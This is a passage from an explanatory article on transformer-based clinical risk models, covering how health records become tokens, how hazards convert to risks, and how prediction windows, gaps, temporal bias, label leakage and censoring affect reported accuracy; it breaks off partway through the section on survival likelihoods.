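# Transformer risk models in clinical practice: prediction windows, censoring and the evidence needed before deployment

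## How a transformer turns a health record into a risk score

A clinical risk score estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop it within a stated period. General practitioners in the United Kingdom use these scores routinely. *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* describes national guidance that recommends a cardiovascular risk assessment every five years for people aged 40 and over. One established tool is QRISK3, a set of equations that Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017) fitted to the records of 7.89 million patients in England in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*. The equations use facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking to estimate a patient's probability of developing cardiovascular disease within ten years.

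A transformer risk model estimates a patient's probability of disease from their health record. The transformer is the neural network design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which take in a sequence of word fragments and compute which fragment is likely to come next. Researchers adapted the design to medicine by replacing the word fragments with diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. They have built models for single diseases, such as pancreatic cancer, and models that cover more than a thousand diseases at once.

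### From record to tokens

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, treat a health record as a stream of events, each with a time, a type and sometimes a value. Take an invented patient, Ruth, born on 1 March 1958. Her record is short:

| Date | Age | Entry | Place on the timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2005 | 47 | Diagnosis: high blood pressure | Before the lookback window |
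| 2 May 2012 | 54 | Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes | Lookback window |
| 2 May 2012 | 54 | Prescription: metformin | Lookback window |
| 14 January 2018 | 59 | Blood test: HbA1c (average blood sugar) | Lookback window |
| 1 March 2018 | 60 | None | Index date |
| 1 September 2021 | 63 | Leaves the practice | Follow-up ends |
| 1 March 2023 | 65 | None | Prediction window ends |

A computer has to turn these entries into tokens, the units that a transformer processes. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is done for Comet, a family of models from the records company Epic with Microsoft and Yale. Each diagnosis code is split into up to three tokens, so Ruth's diabetes (E11.9) becomes one token for the disease and one for the detail. Metformin becomes three tokens. The blood test becomes two, one for the name of the test and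 one for the tenth of all results into which hers falls. Two results in the same tenth get the same tokens, and Waxler and colleagues accept that this hides small changes. Elapsed time also gets tokens, so the five years and eight months between Ruth's diabetes diagnosis and her blood test become eleven "6 month" tokens in a row.

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 400,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank study. Delphi-2M uses much less information. Its input is the first occurrence of each diagnosis, paired with the patient's age in days, plus sex and a few indicators for body mass, smoking and alcohol. Ruth's diabetes is entered as "E11, 19,786 days". Her metformin and blood test are left out because the vocabulary has no tokens for them.

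Next, the network converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers whose values it learns in training. Delphi-2M uses 120 numbers per token. The model encodes age using sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, which give neighbouring ages similar numbers and distant ages different ones. *How Deep is the Signal?* (Raviez, Wang and Delaney, 2026), which predicted bowel cancer from London general-practice records, added three vectors together for each event: one for the code, one for any measured value and one for age.

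### Attention and the output layer

Up to this point each vector describes one event in isolation. Attention is the operation that mixes them. For every event the network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It then compares the query of event i with the key of every event j that it may use, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

weight of j for i = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all permitted events)

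where d is the length of the vectors. The new vector for event i is the weighted average of the value vectors. Suppose that for Ruth's blood test the weights come out as 0.5 on the diabetes diagnosis, 0.3 on metformin and 0.2 on the test itself. The vector for the test then carries the information that this is the blood sugar of someone with treated diabetes. Delphi-2M runs this operation 12 times in parallel in each of 12 successive layers, so later layers combine events that earlier layers have already combined.

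Models that predict the next event apply a mask, which sets the weight on all later events to zero. In the bowel cancer model, the match between two events also depends directly on the number of weeks between them. Shmatko and colleagues found that in Delphi-2M, a cancer diagnosis kept its weight for a long time, while the weight on septicaemia (blood poisoning) faded quickly.

An output layer converts the final vector into a risk, or into a rate used to calculate the risk. Training adjusts all the network's numbers until the outputs fit what happened to past patients, often in two stages. Raviez and colleagues first trained their network to predict the next event of any kind in the records of 3.6 million people. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued training it on the one question of interest, using data from 13,490 people with bowel cancer and 37,321 without.

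### One patient's timeline

Suppose researchers want a model of heart attack risk and use Ruth as a training example. They choose 1 March 2018 as the index date, which is when the model makes its prediction. The input can't include anything recorded after that date. They also set a lookback window of ten years, so the input includes her diabetes, metformin and blood test but leaves out her 2005 diagnosis of high blood pressure.

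The prediction window is the period in which a heart attack counts as an outcome, here the five years to 1 March 2023. Follow-up is the period in which one could have been recorded. Ruth's follow-up lasts three and a half years because she then leaves the practice. Statisticians call her outcome censored, because the record doesn't show whether she had a heart attack in the remaining eighteen months. Some designs also leave out data from just before the outcome. Raviez and colleagues deleted the 12 months of records before each cancer diagnosis so that the model could not rely on tests ordered because a doctor already suspected cancer.

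When a doctor uses the finished model, the index date is today and the whole prediction window lies in the future.

### Hazard, and why a risk needs a window

The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it. Formally, it is the probability that the event happens in a very short interval, given that it has not happened before, divided by the interval's length. A hazard of 1% a year means that among 1,000 people still free of the disease, new cases occur at a rate of 10 a year.

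To get from a constant hazard h to the risk over a period t, cut the period into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about 1 − h × t/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the steps get shorter, the product approaches exp(−h × t). The risk is whatever remains:

risk over t = 1 − exp(−h × t)

If the hazard h stays at 0.01 a year, the risk is 1.0% over one year, 4.9% over five and 9.5% over ten. The ten-year risk is below 10% because people who have had the event are no longer counted as at risk. The difference is large at higher hazards. A hazard of 0.10 a year gives a ten-year risk of 63% rather than 100%.

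The same patient, with the same hazard, can correctly get a score of 1% for a one-year window or 9.5% for a ten-year window. A score of 10% corresponds to a hazard of about 1.05% a year if the window is ten years and about 10.5% a year if it is one. A doctor who sees "10%" without the window cannot tell which of these hazards the patient has, although one is ten times the other.

Delphi-2M outputs a daily rate for each disease, which Shmatko and colleagues convert into a one-year risk using this formula with t = 365.25 days. They consider a constant rate reasonable only over short periods. The hazard of most diseases of old age rises with age, so over a long window h × t must be replaced by the hazard summed over time. The formula also leaves out competing events, such as death from another cause, that could happen before the disease does.

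### Three kinds of output

The simplest design is a yes/no classifier for one fixed window. Its output layer produces a number z for each outcome and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), so a z of −2.2 becomes 10%. In *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that takes the blood tests of people with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer and gives the probability of each of 162 diagnoses within two years. Getting a five-year probability from such a model requires retraining it or assuming something about the hazard after year two.

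A survival model gives risk as a curve over time. In *SurvivEHR*, Gadd, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) trained one on the records of 23 million general-practice patients in the UK. The model outputs the cumulative incidence of each event, which is the probability that the event has happened by a given time, allowing for competing events such as death. The team compared predicted with observed risks at six points between six months and five years.

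A generative model such as Comet estimates risk by simulating the rest of the patient's record. It generates the next event, adds it to the patient's history, and repeats until the prediction window ends. It runs many of these simulations, and the risk is the share that contain the event being predicted. One set of simulations can provide a risk estimate for any disease in the vocabulary, but the estimates are coarse. For new diseases within two years, Waxler and colleagues ran 60 simulations per patient, so the smallest nonzero risk the model could report was about 1.7%, even though every disease in that test affected fewer than 1.5% of patients.

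How a model is trained is partly separate from what it outputs. In *One Loss to Rule Them All*, Jing, Jeanselme and colleagues (2026) compared pretraining on the next token with pretraining on the time until each kind of event. They point out that the usual next-token method ignores censoring. Their version, which predicts times and test values together, did better on average across hospital prediction tasks.

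### Ranking, calibration and predictive value

Suppose a model scores ten patients, two of whom go on to have a heart attack. Those two had scores of 60% and 30%. The other eight had 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 5% and 5%.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Here there are 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs, and the order is right in all but one, where the person with the event scored 30% and the person without it scored 40%. The AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94, compared with 0.5 for chance. Survival models are usually reported with a related measure, the concordance index (C-index), which also accounts for who had the event earlier.

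Positive predictive value requires a cut-off. If the clinic flags everyone with a risk score of 30% or more, it flags three people. Two of them have a heart attack, so the positive predictive value is 67%.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. The ten scores add up to 2.0 expected heart attacks and there were two, so the model is right on average. That is the weakest form of calibration, and ten patients are too few to test for a stronger one. A proper check would take a large group of patients who all scored around 10% and see whether about 10% of them had a heart attack.

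If every score is divided by ten, the patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.94. But the model now predicts 0.2 heart attacks where two occurred, and a clinic using a 30% cut-off flags nobody. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ADNEX, a real model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC of 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery.

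The bowel cancer study shows how this can happen without anyone altering the scores. About 27% of the people in its fine-tuning data had cancer, because the researchers picked only a few controls for each case. A model fitted to that mixture will greatly overestimate the risk for ordinary patients, however well it ranks them. Raviez and colleagues therefore report ranking and make no claim about absolute risk.

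### What transformers are meant to add

QRISK3 rests on Cox regression, which models the hazard as a baseline multiplied by a factor for each patient:

hazard = baseline hazard × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The x's are the patient's risk factors and the b's are weights estimated from data. If diabetes doubles the hazard, it does so whatever else is in the record, unless a statistician has added an interaction term. The inputs are usually a chosen list of facts as of the index date. A transformer can take the whole dated history as input, and developers hope it will learn which combinations and sequences matter.

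The results so far are mixed. When Gadd and colleagues predicted cardiovascular disease within five years of a diabetes diagnosis, the transformer SurvivEHR reached a concordance of 0.691, against 0.665 for Cox regression. The Cox model used only the most recent values, so some of the gain may come from the longer history. But the same transformer given the same history without pretraining reached only 0.648, so it needed the pretraining on millions of other patients to outperform Cox regression. When the researchers used only patients from the North East of England for the final training, Cox regression ranked patients better, at 0.666 against 0.637. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* reports a wider margin in heart failure, where the survival transformer TRisk predicted deaths with a concordance of 0.845, against 0.728 for an older score, though the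 older score had to use substitutes for measurements that routine records lack.

The order and timing of codes may matter less than the transformer's design suggests. In the bowel cancer study, lengthening the lookback window from 2 to 18 years raised the transformer's AUROC from 0.551 to 0.590. A decision-tree method given only a count of each code reached at most 0.589. Both figures are low partly because the study matched each control to a case on age and sex, which removed two of the strongest predictors.

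Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the clinical scores did. It predicted diabetes less well than a single HbA1c result, the blood test in Ruth's record that the model has no token for.

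## How far ahead the model looks, and how close to the diagnosis its data come

The prediction window and the gap together determine which future diagnoses count as outcomes. For a disease with a constant hazard of 2% a year, the risk over three years is 1 − exp(−0.06), or 5.8%. With a gap of one year after the index date, only diagnoses in the second and third years count, and the probability for the same patient, at the same hazard, drops to exp(−0.02) − exp(−0.06), or 3.8%.

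Both choices also affect how well a model appears to rank people. Suppose 30 people in a test group develop a cancer in the first year and another 60 in the two years after that. Most of the early cases have symptoms at the index date, and the model scores them above a cancer-free person in 90% of pairs, compared with 80% for the later cases. The three-year AUROC is the average over all these pairs, (30 × 0.90 + 60 × 0.80) ÷ 90, or 0.83. The one-year AUROC is about 0.90. With a one-year gap that excludes the early cases, the AUROC is 0.80. The same model can therefore have a correct AUROC of 0.90, 0.83 or 0.80, depending on the prediction window and the gap.

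### Pancreatic cancer in Denmark

Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, measured both effects in a disease where early warning would matter a great deal, because about 80% of patients already have locally advanced or metastatic cancer at diagnosis. The team used Danish hospital records from 1977 to 2018, covering 6.2 million patients after filtering, of whom 23,985 had pancreatic cancer. The model's inputs were each patient's age and dated diagnosis codes, with no blood tests, prescriptions or general-practice records.

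The researchers cut each patient's history at many points. Every stretch that began with the first recorded diagnosis and contained at least five diagnoses became a separate example, with the date of its last diagnosis as the index date. The model then estimated the risk of pancreatic cancer within 3, 6, 12, 36 and 60 months from that date.

On patients kept out of training, the transformer's AUROC was 0.908 for cancer within 12 months and 0.879 for cancer within 36 months. The team then trained new models after deleting the codes from the last months before each cancer diagnosis. These are the results for the best model of each kind:

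| Codes deleted before the cancer diagnosis | AUROC for cancer within 36 months |
|---|---|
| None | 0.879 |
| Last 3 months | 0.843 |
| Last 6 months | 0.829 |
| Last 12 months | 0.827 |

The abstract gives 0.83 for the three-month deletion, while the results section gives 0.843. Deleting the last three months of data causes most of the loss. Deleting the nine months before those lowers the figure by only another 0.016.

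AUROC averages over the whole population, but a screening programme would examine only the people at the very top of the ranking, so a drop of 0.036 can matter more than its size suggests. Placido and colleagues imagined a programme that picks the 1,000 highest-risk people out of a million aged 50 or over. About 320 of those picked would develop pancreatic cancer within 12 months when every code was available, compared with about 70 when the last three months were deleted from training. The team treats 70 as a conservative estimate of how many people the programme would newly identify, since doctors may already be watching some of the others.

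### Codes from a work-up already under way

The drop occurs because the Danish cancer patients received diagnosis codes much more often shortly before their cancer was diagnosed. Between twelve and six months before diagnosis, they received about 6,400 codes a month. In the last three months they received 95,358, or about 31,800 a month, which is five times the earlier rate.

In the months before a cancer diagnosis, people go to hospital with symptoms and each visit adds codes to their records, which explains the fivefold increase in recorded diseases. For cancers diagnosed within six months, the codes that contributed most to the model's predictions included jaundice, abdominal pain, weight loss and disease of the bile ducts. They also included "neoplasms of digestive organs", which is close to the diagnosis being predicted. Placido and colleagues point out that a well-trained clinician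 would already suspect pancreatic cancer from codes like these. Type 2 diabetes contributed more when the cancer was further off.

The surge also affects the headline AUROC, because the researchers calculated performance over histories rather than patients, and each history ends at a recorded diagnosis. A patient with ten codes in the final month therefore contributes many more late index dates than early ones. Of all the codes in the last year before cancer, 59% fall in the last three months. If every code ended one history, about 59% of the positive examples behind the 12-month AUROC of 0.908 would end within three months of the cancer diagnosis.

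The team repeated the work with records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The Danish model, applied without retraining, reached an AUROC of only 0.710 for cancer within 36 months. A model trained on the veterans' own records reached 0.775, and deleting the last three months of codes lowered this to 0.76. The loss was smaller than in Denmark, which is consistent with the smaller surge in new codes. The veterans' monthly rate rose about two and a half times, compared with five times in Denmark. However, the groups also differed in many other ways. For example, the typical veteran had 188 codes over 12 years, while the typical Danish patient had 22 over 23 years.

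### Kidney injury, hours ahead

In hospital, the same question arises on a scale of hours. *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a study partly from the company AITRICS, describes models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors recognise it mainly by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. The researchers trained each model three times, with input that ended at the onset of the injury, 48 hours before it or 72 hours before it. They developed the models at one Korean hospital, then tested them at another, in Chuncheon, and on intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital.

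| Transformer's input ends | Development hospital | Chuncheon | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| At onset | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| 48 hours before | 0.907 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 72 hours before | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |

At the development hospital, the transformer predicted kidney injury three days ahead almost as well as it recognised it, but this did not hold at the other two hospitals. The development hospital's results alone would therefore overstate how well the model predicts that far ahead. In Chuncheon, with input ending 72 hours before onset, logistic regression (0.779) and a decision-tree method (0.799) both ranked patients slightly better than the transformer did.

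Lee and colleagues reasonably call the zero-hour task "diagnostic". Its input covers the whole deterioration until the patient meets the definition, presumably including creatinine results that were already rising.

The team also ran a simulation closer to how a ward would use such a model, scoring each patient every 12 hours over the three days before onset with only the data available at each point. In Chuncheon, the transformer trained on data up to onset had an AUROC of 0.765 three days before the injury and 0.947 at onset. On MIMIC-IV the figures were 0.732 and 0.981. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model for continuous monitoring should be trained on the whole course of the illness, because the versions trained at 72 hours gave unstable results and often failed to improve as the injury approached. That is a reasonable argument about training, but an AUROC of 0.96 at onset does not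 measure how well a model predicts the injury three days ahead.

The comparison group is also a problem, because patients with kidney injury had to have been in hospital for at least 96 hours, while the others needed only 24. The median stay in the MIMIC-IV group was 1.6 days. Patients with the injury therefore tended to have longer records, and a model might predict the injury from record length alone.

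The position of the index date can matter as much for other hospital conditions. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 studies of delirium, an acute state of confusion. One transformer in the review had an AUROC of 0.82 when predicting at admission and up to 0.95 at discharge, when it is too late for staff to prevent delirium during that stay. Huang and colleagues warn that predictions at different horizons "are not interchangeable tasks", and that differences in AUROC between studies may reflect timing rather than a better type of model.

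Which model performs best can depend on how far ahead it predicts. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared models that predict type 2 diabetes. A graph-based network did best when the diagnosis was at most a year and a half away, while a recurrent network did best when it was further away.

### Delphi-2M and the meaning of "after 10 years"

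Delphi-2M, which covers more than a thousand diseases, has the longest horizon of the models discussed here. Shmatko and colleagues report an average AUROC of about 0.76 when the model can use all data up to the diagnosis, falling to 0.70 "after 10 years". They acknowledge that the higher figure partly reflects acute illness and diagnostic refinements in the weeks or months before the diagnosis. They take the lower figure as evidence that the model is also relevant to long-term forecasting.

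Mark van de Wiel, a statistician, questioned this in *Can we really ‘learn the natural history of human disease’?*, a blog post for VVSOR, the Dutch society for statistics and operations research. He could not tell from the paper which of two tasks the researchers had tested. For diabetes, "after 10 years" could mean predicting whether a person who is still free of the disease in ten years' time develops it after that, or whether the person has it by then, whenever it began. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, the probability of having developed diabetes by year ten is 18%, while the probability of developing it during year eleven, for someone still free of it, is 2%. Predicting who has diabetes by year ten is also easier, because the test includes people who get the diagnosis next month, and they are easier to pick out.

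The procedure in the paper's Methods section matches neither exactly. The researchers started with people who had developed the disease and grouped them by age at diagnosis into five-year brackets between 50 and 80. They then added controls of matching age to each bracket. For the analyses with a gap, they used only record entries made at least the chosen number of months before the diagnosis.

A woman who develops diabetes at 68 gets a score based on her record up to age 58. The AUROC is the probability that her score is higher than that of a control of similar age. The ten years always end at the diagnosis, which rules out the easier "by year ten" reading, where early diagnoses could inflate the result. But the researchers did not follow people who were free of diabetes at year ten from that point on, as the stricter reading would require. They define the cut-off only in relation to the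 date of the disease, which controls do not have, and they do not explain in the Methods section how much of a control's record the model could use.

Shmatko and colleagues also tested the model on everyone in UK Biobank who was alive on 1 July 2020. They gave it each person's records up to that date, ignored the next twelve months, and counted new diagnoses between July 2021 and July 2022. The average AUROC was 0.69, and a Danish test of the same design gave 0.67.

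The forward test, looking one to two years ahead, therefore produced about the same figure as the backward test did at ten years. The two averages cover different sets of people and diseases, so the direction of counting may not be the cause. Still, the 0.69 is the right figure for how well Delphi-2M ranks people from a given day onwards, though it may not hold for ten years.

### Counting back from a diagnosis or forward from a date

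A case-control study compares the earlier records of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. Researchers often choose the record for each case by counting back from the diagnosis, for example to the month three months before it. A doctor can't do the same, because they don't know which patients are three months away from a diagnosis. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) call the resulting error temporal bias, meaning that the study over-represents one part of the path from health to disease, usually the part near the end.

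They demonstrated the bias with childbirth, where the path is well known. From US insurance claims for 2015 they took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 matched women who did not give birth that year. They then trained models to tell the two groups apart in two ways:

- The case-control models used one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the other women.
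- The cohort models used the claims from January for everyone, and predicted who would give birth during the rest of the year.

The case-control models did very well on other records from three months before a birth, but far worse on everyone's January claims. A woman who gives birth in November is not yet pregnant in January, or has only just conceived, so her claims contain none of the codes the models had learned to rely on. The models classed such women as non-mothers with high confidence. The cohort models scored between these two results, which is about as well as any model can do with January's information.

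The recurrent neural network, a more powerful model than logistic regression, did better on the case-control test but worse on the January claims, because it had learned the artificial task more thoroughly.

Childbirth is an extreme example because the signal begins at conception. The bias may be smaller for the many diseases that develop gradually. Yuan and colleagues tried to estimate it for lipoprotein(a), a blood protein linked to heart attacks. They used a large study that had measured the protein in cases only when they arrived at hospital with a heart attack, and simulated how levels might have risen beforehand. When the simulated rise was gradual, the association shrank to between 17% and 64% of its reported size. The range is wide because the study had no earlier measurements, so the simulated rises were guesses.

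Researchers can avoid the problem by using a fixed calendar date or birthday as the index date for everyone. They can also vary the time between the index date and the diagnosis at random, going far enough back to cover the whole development of the disease. Or they can take many index dates from each patient and weight them to match how often they occur in practice.

Placido and colleagues took many index dates from each patient, which protects their model from the worst of this. But their dates cluster near the diagnosis, as the code counts show, and they count the gap backwards from the diagnosis. A hospital using the model couldn't delete the last three months of records before a cancer diagnosis, because it wouldn't know when, or whether, the diagnosis was coming.

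A gap counted forwards from the scoring date avoids this. Suppose a hospital scores all its patients on 1 January 2027. It ignores pancreatic cancers that doctors find before 1 April and counts those they find from then until the end of 2029. The scores use no later data, so the hospital could produce them the same way in daily practice. Patients with jaundice on 1 January will still get high scores, and many will be diagnosed by March. The researchers have to decide whether to leave these people out of the test or count them as false alarms, and the positive predictive value depends on that choice.

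### How much of the past to include

The lookback window determines how far back the input data go. A longer window adds information, but also old entries that may be unrelated to the outcome. In the bowel cancer study from London, a longer window slightly improved the transformer's performance.

In *Dialysis Risk Prediction and Treatment Effect Estimation for AKI patients*, Pande, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a transformer. They used the records of 81,401 people with acute kidney injury to predict who would need dialysis or develop end-stage kidney disease within 730 days.

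| Model | AUROC with 90 days of records | AUROC with 365 days of records |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.694 | 0.657 |
| Logistic regression | 0.665 | 0.697 |
| Support vector machine (another standard classifier) | 0.495 | 0.573 |

Pande and colleagues suggest that the longer period added irrelevant codes, which acted as noise for the transformer. That may be so, but both simpler models improved with the same extra data, so the longer records evidently contained something useful that the transformer failed to learn.

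The difference of 0.037 could easily be chance. Only 1.1% of the patients, about 900 people, had the outcome, and the test set held only some of them. The team gives no confidence intervals. The two versions also appear to make their predictions at different times. The observation period seems to start at the same point in both, and the prediction window starts when it ends. If so, the 365-day version makes its prediction nine months later. Pande and colleagues excluded events during the observation period to keep the outcome from leaking into the input, so anyone who needed dialysis between days 90 and 365 counts as a case in the shorter version but not in the longer one. To isolate the effect of lookback, researchers would have to keep the index date and the patients the same and change only the start of the record.

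Older research on diet ran into a similar difficulty. A Spanish case-control study of olive oil consumption over the past year found that it protected against heart attacks. An Italian study covered two years and found no protective effect. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with data from nearly 100,000 American nurses. The protective effect appeared when the simulated studies looked back one year, but when they looked back two years, only 41% found a statistically significant effect. Yuan and colleagues attribute the Spanish finding to the study's method rather than to olive oil.

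A model's stated lookback window can also be longer than the period its data cover. The Danish register contains hospital admissions from 1977 but outpatient and emergency visits only from 1995. A model with a ten-year lookback and an index date in 2000 would have ten years of admissions but only five years of outpatient and emergency visits.

### Entries that arrive late

Even a model restricted to data dated up to its index date can use information from the future if the dates in the record are misleading. Diagnosis codes are the most common source of this leakage. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide for researchers, explains that hospital coders typically enter them after discharge for billing. The codes do not show when a doctor made the diagnosis. A research database may link them only to an admission number,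 and researchers may mistakenly treat them as known from the first day of the admission.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models for outcomes within the same admission used diagnostic codes as input. They then trained their own models to predict death in hospital from these codes, and the models were highly accurate. However, the most important codes included an encounter for palliative care and brain death, and a prediction of death is of no use once a patient has a code for brain death.

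Other fields can leak in the same way. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), which predicts deaths in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data, corrects an earlier version of the work. The researchers audited that version and found that its input included the total length of the stay, which staff only know at discharge. Longer stays are associated with death. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) points out that even correctly timed entries can cause a related problem, because orders for comfort care near the end of a stay reveal that staff already expect the patient to die. The researchers therefore used only the first 48 hours of each stay for their main test in intensive care.

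A better model does not solve the problem of inputs that already reflect the diagnosis. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared ten models of very different kinds, and all had an AUROC of about 0.89. When the researchers removed two survey answers that reflected an existing diagnosis, each model's AUROC fell by about 0.05.

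*EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the damage that wrong dates do. Its software stores both the event time, when something happened, and the availability time, when the result could be seen. It admits an entry only if both times come before the prediction. In one example from MIMIC-IV, a patient had blood taken for a thyroid test about 40 hours after admission, and the result arrived at 48 hours, so a prediction at 44 hours may not use it. For another patient's lung fluid sample, the delay was about two months.

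The team then used a logistic regression on counts of codes, not a transformer, to predict death by the day after discharge for 131,007 patients from MIMIC-IV. In the filtered version, the model could use only entries available at the time. In the backdated version, the researchers moved all the stay's diagnosis codes to the time of admission, as a careless conversion of the database would.

| Hours after admission | Filtered in training and testing | Backdated in training and testing | Backdated in training, filtered in testing |
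|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.829 | 0.965 | 0.642 |
| 12 | 0.839 | 0.969 | 0.660 |
| 24 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.669 |
| 48 | 0.863 | 0.963 | 0.694 |

Researchers who backdated the codes without noticing would publish an AUROC of 0.965 for predictions six hours after admission. A hospital that installed their model would get 0.642, because the codes the model depends on do not exist yet at six hours. A model trained on correctly dated records would have given the hospital 0.829. The leak therefore inflates the published figure and leaves the hospital with a worse model.

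The backdated model's figures also change suspiciously little over time. A model that uses only the information available at each point should improve as results come in, and the filtered model does, from 0.829 at six hours to 0.863 at 48 hours. The backdated model has nearly all the information from the start, so later results add little.

Ignoring the delay in test results did far less harm. Yang and colleagues tested both models on filtered records, and the one trained with event times alone came within 0.012 of the properly filtered one. Nearly all the harm in this experiment came from the diagnosis codes. Slow results might matter more for a model that relies on laboratory tests and makes a new prediction every hour.

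Even the filtered figures have two limits. First, Yang and colleagues included only patients who stayed at least 72 hours, but nobody can know six hours after admission who will stay that long. Second, many databases do not record when entries became available. In MIMIC-IV, the software had to treat 11.3% of timed entries as available as soon as they happened. In a University of Colorado dataset the share was 99.8%, so the filter could have almost no effect there.

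### What a stated window and gap must specify

"Predicts pancreatic cancer up to three years in advance" could describe almost any of the designs above. To know what a score means, a doctor or a hospital needs the following details:

- the event that sets the index date, such as a routine appointment, a new diagnosis or a fixed day of the year
- who can receive a score on that date, using only facts known by then
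- when the prediction window opens and closes, counted forwards from the index date
- whether a gap counts forwards from the index date or back from the diagnosis, and whether it applies in training, in testing or in both
- what happens in the test to people whose diagnosis falls inside the gap
- how far back the input goes, and whether each source of data covers that whole period
- whether the dates in the record show when something happened or when staff could first see it

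A complete statement for an invented model might read as follows. The score applies to people aged 50 to 79 with no record of pancreatic cancer, on the day of any general-practice appointment. It gives the probability of a first diagnosis of pancreatic cancer between 3 and 36 months later. The input is all data from the past ten years that had reached the practice's computer by the previous midnight. The test excluded people diagnosed within three months of the appointment.

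The developers should also report the result with the people the gap excludes put back in, because the model will score patients with jaundice and weight loss once it is in use, and they will receive many of the highest scores. This result indicates how many of the people the model flags will turn out to have cancer, including those already due for a scan. The result with the gap indicates how many cancers the model might find that doctors do not already suspect.

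## Patients whose follow-up ends early

To check a ten-year risk score, researchers need people whose records cover all ten years, and many records are shorter. Patients move house, change hospital or die, and every research database has a last day of data collection. Ruth's outcome is censored because she left her practice three and a half years into a five-year prediction window. The full term is right-censoring, because the missing part is at the right-hand end of the timeline.

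A yes/no classifier has no natural place for Ruth. Training compares its predicted probability p with a label y, which is 1 if the event happened in the window and 0 if it did not, usually through this loss:

loss = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Ruth's y is unknown. *A jackknife approach to estimate the prediction uncertainty from binary classifiers under right-censoring* (2025) points out that this is true of anyone whose follow-up ends before both the event and the end of the window. Developers who keep the classifier can label such people 0 or leave them out, but both choices produce wrong risk estimates.

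### Half the patients leave after five years

Suppose 1,000 people all have a hazard of 2% a year. Researchers can follow 500 of them for the full ten-year window and the other 500 for only five years, for reasons unrelated to their health. Everyone's true ten-year risk is the same, 1 − exp(−0.02 × 10), or 18.1%.

On average, the fully followed group has 90.6 recorded events. The other group has 500 × (1 − exp(−0.02 × 5)), or 47.6, and its remaining 452.4 members leave at year five without one. The researchers therefore have 138.2 events, and their estimate depends on what they divide by:

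| Treatment of people who left without an event | Calculation | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as event-free | 138.2 ÷ 1,000 | 13.8% |
| Drop them | 138.2 ÷ 547.6 | 25.2% |
| Count the years they were observed | 138.2 ÷ 6,911 person-years = 2.0% a year | 18.1% |

The first method assumes that nobody who left had an event in the five years after leaving. The second overestimates the risk because patients with short follow-up stay in the data only if they have an event. As *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights for the evaluation of survival prediction error* (2025) explains, people whose events come late are more likely to leave before the event, so the remaining sample has too many early events.

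The researchers could correctly drop people by keeping only the 500 whose follow-up would have lasted ten years whatever happened to them, which gives 90.6 ÷ 500, or 18.1%. But they would need to know how long they could have followed each person who had an event, and they would lose a third of their events.

A single correction factor can't fix the errors from either wrong method, because the error differs between patients. Suppose the patients with short follow-up are students, who tend to move away, and the record shows who is a student. A classifier trained by the first method learns a risk of 9.5% for students and 18.1% for everyone else, although both groups have the same hazard. Trained by the second method, it learns a risk of 100% for students, because the only students left in the data are those who had an event. A transformer that takes in a patient's whole history has many such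 clues to how long similar patients stay in follow-up.

### Three ways to use incomplete follow-up

**The survival likelihood.** Write h(t) for the hazard at time t and S(t) for the probability of getting to time t without the event, which is exp(−the hazard summed up to t). Each person then contributes one factor to the likelihood, the probability of the data under the model:

- someone with an event at time t contributes h(t) × S(t)
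- someone who leaves at time c without an event contributes S(c)

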